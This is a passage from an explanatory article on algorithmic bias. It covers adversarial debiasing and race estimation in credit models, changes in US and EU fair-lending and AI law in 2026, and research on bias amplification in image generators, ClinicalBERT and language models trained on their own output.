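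The study does not show how much of this came from the adversary. Four companies also built their own credit models. Two searches using adversarial debiasing worked well on these models, but the researchers' direct penalty on XGBoost gave similar results. The evidence therefore favors automated search over dropping features, but does not show that an adversary is better than a penalty.

The alternative models were still clearly fairer than the starting models under one kind of distribution shift. The researchers built a second dataset with more applicants from areas where many households of color live, which raised the minority share from about 20% to 30%. Every model was less accurate and less fair on this dataset. The shift was milder than moving a diagnostic model to another hospital, because the data still came from the same credit bureau.

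### Estimating race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law from 1974, prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from asking about race, with mortgages as the main exception. Starting January 1, 2028, lenders will also have to collect data on small-business loans, under a 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. For a credit card or personal loan, the adversary usually has to learn from estimates of race.

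ZestFinance's document names Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two kinds of census information:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that 0.02% of the country's Black people and 0.005% of its White people live in a certain area. The odds are then four to one, so the method estimates an 80% chance that someone with that surname in that area is Black.

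If the errors in these estimates have nothing to do with credit scores, they shrink the measured gap by a fixed factor. Let q_A be the share of people labeled A who really belong to A, and q_B the same for B. Then

measured gap = (q_A + q_B − 1) × true gap

With q_A at 0.9 and q_B at 0.7, the 22-point gap in the table would appear as 13 points, and an AIR of 0.72 as 0.83. This apparent improvement is as large as the one automated method 1 achieved, but no applicant would be better off. The adversary would also receive a weaker signal, so the lender would need a larger penalty weight. Closing the measured gap would still close the true one.

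But the errors probably do depend on people's circumstances. The method is most likely to miss Black applicants who live in mostly White areas and have surnames common among White people, and their finances may differ from those of other Black applicants. The invented example below shows approvals after debiasing.

| | People | Estimated group | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 | A | 216 (80%) |
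| Group B, labeled correctly | 100 | B | 76 (76%) |
| Group B, labeled as A | 30 | A | 12 (40%) |

The approval rates are 80% for true members of group A and 68% for true members of group B, but the estimated labels put both groups at 76%, so there seems to be nothing left to correct. If the mislabeled people were better off than the rest of group B, the estimates would exaggerate the gap instead, and the adversary would overcorrect.

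ZestFinance suggests repeating the analysis with different confidence thresholds for the estimates. This shows whether the result depends on uncertain cases, but a strict threshold leaves mainly people whose names and neighborhoods are typical of their group. For some groups, the estimates are too unreliable to use at all. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart, did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants for this reason (*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, 2022).

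Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to search on the second dataset without its race estimates. Two automated methods did nearly as well by predicting race themselves, although reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by another 1 or 2 points. The study also used estimated race to judge these results, so it does not show that estimation errors are harmless.

### Is training against race itself discrimination?

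US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Relman Colfax explains that, with limited exceptions, a credit model that uses such an attribute or a close proxy as a variable falls under this heading. Disparate impact can occur without any intent, and courts and regulators have traditionally tested for it in three steps:

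1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could an alternative with less impact still serve that need?

Adversarial debiasing is a way to find the alternative in step 3. But using race to avoid disparate impact might itself count as disparate treatment. Two of the remedies described earlier are clearly risky for lenders: a separate threshold for each race, and a model that takes the protected attribute as an input, like Zhang and colleagues' census predictor.

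Defenders of adversarial debiasing argue that the finished model never receives anyone's race, so two applicants with identical files get the same score whatever their race. Lenders also have to look at race to find a less discriminatory model. They have long dropped variables because they widen the racial gap, and that also uses race to design the model.

The case against the method is that race affects every weight in the model. In ZestFinance's design, the adversary learns from race labels or estimates, and the credit model is trained partly to increase the adversary's error. Zest AI's *Automating the search for the fairest model* says that its search does not introduce protected-class data to train the model. For this design, that is true only in the sense that the credit model does not take race as an input.

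Training could also turn an ordinary feature into a substitute for race. Suppose people in one group more often have short credit histories, and a short history predicts default. The adversary might reduce the weight on this feature, making the model rely less on something associated with race. A strong enough penalty might reverse the weight, so that a short history raised an applicant's score. The model would then use the feature because it identifies the group, not because it predicts repayment. That looks much more like the close proxy that the law prohibits.

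Relman Colfax checked whether each variable in Upstart's model predicted the outcome solely or largely because of its link to a protected group. A lender could use the same review to look for reversed weights in a debiased model, although Relman Colfax warns that it cannot assess combinations of variables. Because Upstart's adjustment is a separate model, it is easier to see what debiasing changed, but a critic could also point to the adjustment as the part of the score that exists only because of race.

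FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) listed the legality of such techniques as one question regulators could give guidance on. The automated method that built models without using race, and had a separate compliance team compare their fairness, is probably easier to defend. It also performed well in the tests, so a cautious lender may not need adversarial training.

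### The dispute over searching for alternatives

Lenders and their critics also disagree about whether a lender must look for a fairer model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law implies such a duty. Many models can be equally accurate for the same task, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists. However, developers are unlikely to find it unless they search. On this view, a lender that never searches cannot claim that its disparities are unavoidable.

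The opposing argument is that a racial gap in approvals may reflect real differences in the risk of default. An open-ended duty to search would then require lenders to keep looking for an alternative model that may not exist at an acceptable cost. FinRegLab noted in 2023 that regulators had not made clear when and how lenders should search. However, the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* describes examiners assessing whether lenders had searched for alternatives to their models.

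*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews, found that US lenders do more to prevent discrimination than organizations in most other fields, but differ widely in how they test models and search for alternatives. Upturn, which published the study, attributes these efforts mainly to examinations by regulators.

Even a lender that searches for alternative models has to decide how much accuracy it can give up. Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about this. In 2022, Relman Colfax found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants', which called for a search under its method. (All three alternatives in the table above would still fall short of 90%.) The monitor then identified a model that would probably have been a workable alternative, but Upstart had updated its own model in the meantime.

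The monitor's standard allowed for uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 0.850 on some measure of accuracy, but its performance on future borrowers could plausibly be from 0.840 to 0.860. An alternative expected to score 0.845 falls within that range, so the monitor would presume that it meets the business need. Under a stricter standard, it would fail for scoring below 0.850. In this example, a model that lost 2.5 points, like those in Blattner and colleagues' study, would fail even the monitor's standard, but one with a smaller penalty weight might pass.

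Upstart and the monitor never resolved their disagreement. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that Upstart rejected a change because it would make the model less accurate. The monitor argued that an alternative need not exactly match the original's performance to be workable. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

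### The change in US law in 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, 2026, that weakens the legal case for searching. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test", the basis for disparate impact claims, from Regulation B and states that ECOA does not recognize such claims. It also bars lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs.

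Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a return to the text of the statute. It argues that the CFPB had relied on broad theories of unintended bias without showing what caused the disparities. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* replies that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent positions from Congress, courts and regulators. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted the rule even though most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal.

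Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The rule also leaves unchanged the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Massachusetts has already applied its law to machine learning. In July 2025, according to RiskTemplate's *Disparate Impact Testing for AI Lending Models* (2026), its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company whose model had disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants.

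The change makes adversarial debiasing less attractive to lenders. Previously, a lender risked violating ECOA if it ignored a fairer alternative or if it used race improperly to find one. Under the CFPB's reading, only the second risk remains, so the legally safest course for a credit card lender may be not to look for fairer alternatives. Mortgage lenders, and lenders in states with their own disparate impact laws, still have to consider both risks.

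### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law instead permits the use of sensitive data under strict conditions. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and religion, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so training an adversary to predict them never depended on this permission, though ordinary data protection rules apply.

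The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, 2026, amended the Act. BILL, a tracker of legislation, lists the deletion of Article 10(5) and its replacement by a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the main conditions for high-risk systems:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the purpose.
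- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a also extends the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

These conditions fit a single audit better than they fit adversarial debiasing. A lender that retrains its model every few months needs group labels each time, but may have had to delete them after the last correction. The lender would also have to explain why it needs an adversary trained on real ethnicity data if synthetic data or a simpler method would work.

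The amendments are in force, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Until then, the Act allows a European lender to use ethnicity data to correct its credit model, but does not require it to examine the training data for bias, which would give it a reason to use the ethnicity data.

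## Image generators and language models: amplification where the adversarial method fits poorly

Unlike a credit model, which produces a score, an image generator or language model produces pictures or text, often in response to a request that mentions no group. To measure amplification, researchers have to decide which group each output depicts and which part of a very large training set to compare it with. The choice of comparison data can completely change the result.

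### Counting people in generated pictures

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations, using four prompts that did not mention gender and generating 500 images per prompt and occupation. CLIP then classified each person as a man or a woman, and the researchers kept only the images on which it was at least 90% confident. They did the same with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

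amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. (The average leaves out occupations that lean toward men in one set and toward women in the other.)

However, captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. The prompts never stated gender, so they resembled only the captions that also left it out. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated gender and 10% of the rest. The model's images of engineers also showed 10% women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts and captions that matched more closely.

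| Training captions compared | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that do not state gender | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompt, gender not stated | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

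Mismatched text thus accounts for about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The last row understates the model's amplification because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. On only the captions that omit gender, amplification was 2.05 points, small but still statistically distinguishable from zero.

None of this helps a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten, but it does change the likely remedy. If the skew comes from how people write captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. The wording of the prompt matters too. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so an audit that used a single prompt could find a skew in either direction.

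Some claims of amplification are made without comparing a model's outputs with its training data. In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that biases in model outputs typically exceed those in the training data and in people. One study they cite, by Bianchi and colleagues, compared Stable Diffusion's images with real-world statistics. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that this comparison cannot show whether the model amplified a bias or inherited it from the training data.

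### Settings that change the bias of a finished model

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The sampler controls this process, and users can change its settings without retraining the model. These settings include the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise added along the way and how closely the picture follows the request. Roos and colleagues tested whether the settings alone could raise or lower bias, which they measured as the share of pictures with the usual pairing, such as a male lawyer.

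The setting for following the request is called guidance. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the request and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with request + w × (prediction with request − prediction without it)

A simplified calculation shows how this can amplify bias. Suppose a dataset contains two digits, each with its own usual background color in 90% of its pictures, and each color makes up half of the dataset. In the ideal case, guidance multiplies a color's share within a digit by (share within the digit / share overall)ʷ. With w = 1, the usual color gets 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and the other color gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the usual color would appear in 99% of the digit's pictures instead of 90%. Real samplers follow this formula only approximately.

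Roos and colleagues found the same tendency in trained models. They used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which most young people are women and most old people are men. The models' pictures were less biased than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more biased with strong guidance. The size of the effect on faces is uncertain because the paper gives the share of BFFHQ photographs that fit the age and gender pattern as both 95% and 99.5%.

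The number of steps had a similar effect. On a ten-digit dataset in which 90% of the backgrounds matched the digit, few steps reduced the bias and many steps amplified it. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, so women went from about 1 in 20 of the lawyers to about 1 in 77. A score for picture quality leveled off early while the share of men kept rising, so using fewer steps could reduce the bias with little loss of quality. They had no matching figure for lawyers in the training data, so this result shows that the bias changed but not whether the model amplified it.

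They suspect that taking few steps introduces numerical errors that push some pictures toward rarer combinations, and that fresh noise gives pictures more chances to drift toward common ones. Fresh noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of steps mattered with Stable Diffusion even when the sampler added none. With colored digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise.

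Two teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it amplifies bias. Tests of adversarial debiasing would have the same problem. The method changes a model's weights but not its sampler, so a reduction measured at one guidance strength might disappear at another. Roos and colleagues also found that changing the settings could not remove the bias completely.

### ClinicalBERT and the notes it learned from

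*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* makes one of the strongest claims of amplification in language models. ClinicalBERT fills in missing words and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. The audit inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes, then compared the probabilities of words such as "refused" and "agitated" with those for a White man in the same sentence.

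The audit reports 32 statistically significant differences, although its tables list only 17. For each difference, it checked whether the word was more or less common in the notes of patients from that racial group. In 21 of the 32 (65.6%), the model's difference ran in the opposite direction from the one in the notes, which the audit counts as amplification.

By the usual definition, these results are not amplification. "Requested" appears 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients, reversing the association in the data. A model that amplified the association would make the word far more probable for Black patients. The audit would have classed that result as a reflection of the data, so a model could turn every twofold difference into a tenfold one and still score zero.

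The baseline is also weak because it ignores context and counts words by race alone, while the test sentences specify both race and gender. The counts come from patients' whole records, but individual sentences in them may rarely state the patient's race, so the model may have had few examples of the phrases used in the test.

Some of the counts appear tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of roughly 2,100 words. The rates for Black patients suggest a sample of about 13,000. If so, "agitated" appears six times in the notes about Black patients, a rate of 4.62 per 10,000 words, compared with 4.38 for White patients. One fewer occurrence would have reversed the comparison and turned two of the "contradictions" into "reflections".

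The audit suggests that ClinicalBERT's associations do not simply reproduce word counts, and that balancing those counts might not remove them. It does not show how often the model amplifies bias.

### Selecting answers by preference

Many language models are trained further by having people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, usually written by the model being trained, which learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can amplify bias even if the people comparing the answers are unbiased. If the biased answers are also better written, people will choose them for their quality, but the comparison doesn't record that reason.

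In one experiment by Hahm and colleagues, selecting answers by learned preferences amplified a bias when only 5% of the comparisons favored a biased answer over an unbiased one. Existing remedies reduced the bias only by giving up some of the improvement in quality. The researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their models, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

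### Models that learn from model output

Developers train new models on web data, which increasingly includes model-written text and machine-labeled pictures. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes when this makes bias grow. In its setup, each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the latest model, and a new model then trains on everything collected so far.

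Suppose each model's predictions exceed the bias in its own training data by at most δ. Let e be the excess that has built up in the training data, compared with data labeled only by people. New examples from the model have an excess of up to e + δ, and new examples from people have none. The excess stops growing when the average for the new examples equals e:

k(e + δ) / (m + k) = e, so e = kδ/m

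The model's own excess is then at most

e + δ = δ × (m + k)/m

Bias therefore stays bounded if each model nearly reproduces the rates in its data and people keep supplying new examples. If models label 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, and at 50% it is 2δ. Without new human examples, there is no limit. The result assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that the model's predictions don't change which pictures people take or which questions they ask.

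The experiments included a stable case and an unstable one. In the stable case, half the pictures in the dataset showed dogs, and models labeled 80% of the new pictures. The share predicted to be dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. The classifier also became more accurate, so a developer could see better performance while the bias slowly increased.

The unstable case was imSitu. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women were 60% to 80% of the people, with an average of 70%. The first model predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was already 20 points. The limit of 5δ is then 100 points, which is too loose to constrain the bias. After 16 rounds the share of women reached 97%, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Male-leaning activities also became more male.

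How a language model chooses its words affects δ. Always choosing the most likely option exaggerates the majority pattern, as in the 70/30 example at the start, while choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities preserves it. Taori and Hashimoto compared the two approaches in GPT-2, an early language model, by counting quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text.

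Training the model until it had nearly memorized its data lowered the final figure for the search method from 5.7 to 0.8. But this made the model much worse at predicting new text, with perplexity rising from 32 to 599. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that such loops can create unfairness even from unbiased data. In one of their setups, every label comes from the previous model, so m is zero and small errors can build up without limit. When they combined this setup with image generators that learned from earlier generators' pictures, accuracy on photographs of celebrities fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Choosing training batches that represented every combination of group and label reduced the harm but required group labels in every generation.

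Evidence on how to stop a feedback loop in language models is less settled. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own text and found that its sentence completions leaned further to the political right each time. In the first version, they reported that two of their three remedies worked against both the growing bias and model collapse, a general loss of quality in models that learn from their own output. In the revised version, they report that bias amplification persisted even when the remedies reduced collapse. They also trace the two problems to different sets of neurons, which would explain why fixing one need not fix the other.

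Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies of people in 28 professions. In each round, the model wrote biographies and was then trained on them. It wrote them either by continuing the opening words of human-written biographies or after being shown three human-written examples. The gap in the table summarizes how differently the model recognized men's and women's professions, and zero means no difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four answers per question.

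| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, new biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 16.36 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 18.82 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5% | 15.64 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8% | 13.93 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 13.45 | 24.6% |

With continued biographies, the gap rose by almost half. The model became worse at recognizing male nurses relative to female ones, and female professors relative to male ones, so existing associations grew stronger. Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before ordinary measures show a problem. The first round supports this, because the gap widened while the MMLU score barely changed, but by the fifth round the score had fallen by ten points.

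Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.07 to 10.55, but the researchers measured it on each round's training text. Model-written text is probably easier to predict than human text, so this isn't evidence that the model was getting better.

With new biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting point. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at choosing between two professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%. The fall may therefore be another case of a gap narrowing because the model performed worse. The table gives one figure per round with no margin of error, and the gap moves by several points between rounds, so small differences mean little.

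The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider concern that generators over-represent the most common patterns in their data, while developers now produce large amounts of synthetic text for training.

### Why an adversary is hard to add

A classifier's predictions can reveal no information about a person's gender, but in a generated picture of an engineer, the person's apparent gender is part of the output. An adversary trained to recognize gender in each picture would succeed on almost any clear image, so training the generator against it would reward blurred faces or people of ambiguous gender rather than an even mix of men and women.

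A better-designed adversary would predict the requested occupation from the gender of the person in the picture. It would fail if every occupation had the same gender mix. But its gradient would have to pass back through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation. In text generation, the gradient cannot pass directly through the choice of a word because that choice is discrete, like a yes-or-no decision. Developers could apply an adversary to a model's internal features instead, but the experiments on tweets showed that an adversary's failure on such features proves little.

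Equalized odds is also hard to define here, because a request for a picture of an engineer has no true outcome to compare with.

Some tasks require group information. When captions stated a person's gender, Stable Diffusion depicted that gender 98.41% of the time in Seshadri and colleagues' test. An adversary that removed gender from the model's features would damage this ability, so a user who asked for a female mechanic might get an image of a man. A medical model likewise must use a patient's sex to answer questions about pregnancy or prostate cancer. The adversary would have to remove gender for some requests and keep it for others, and someone would have to label which were which.

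There is also more than one attribute to hide. Marin-Llobet and colleagues list studies that found bias by race, skin tone, gender, age, disability, dialect, religion, weight and face shape. Web data rarely come with labels for any of these. Labeling only one would still let a model exploit the others, as happened with Biased MNIST.

Some bias also appears only indirectly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe research in which language models spoke well of African Americans when asked about them, but assigned lower-status jobs to people who wrote in African American English than to people who wrote the same content in Standard American English. According to their commentary, training on human preferences reduces open bias but does not seem to affect this hidden kind. An adversary trained only on texts that name a group could miss it too.

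Retraining is a further obstacle. Even the small face generator in Roos and colleagues' study, which made pictures 64 pixels wide, processed 60 million training images. Stable Diffusion's training set contained 2.3 billion captioned pictures. Adversarial training usually requires several runs to find a workable penalty weight, and each run would add to the computation. Fine-tuning a finished model takes less computation, but developers would have to check the result again after every later stage of training.

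Bias can also enter after training. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents work together to predict students' results, and instructed one or all of them to favor one gender. In one set of three agents, instructing all of them shifted the gap in predicted failure rates by 36.6 points, about twice the sum of the shifts from instructing each one alone. Debiasing a model's weights beforehand would not necessarily protect it against such instructions.

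The adversary tested earlier on CLIP's features reduced amplification only slightly, but that system classified images rather than generating them, so the result is weak evidence about whether an adversary would reduce amplification in image generators.

Proskurina and colleagues list several methods for language models that don't train two networks against each other, including changing how the model chooses words, shifting its internal activations as it generates text, and removing linear traces of a protected attribute. The first two leave the model's weights unchanged, as Google's small corrections for moderation did, so developers can adjust these methods for each use.

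Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that any simple method will remove bias entirely and argue that cleaner data will probably not be enough. (One of them owns shares in a company that works on debiasing.) They propose independent audits with a shared set of indirect tests, and a public register that shows whether each new model is more or less biased than the last. They also ask developers to give auditors copies of a model from successive stages of training, so that auditors could tell whether a bias came from the original text, fine-tuning or human preferences.
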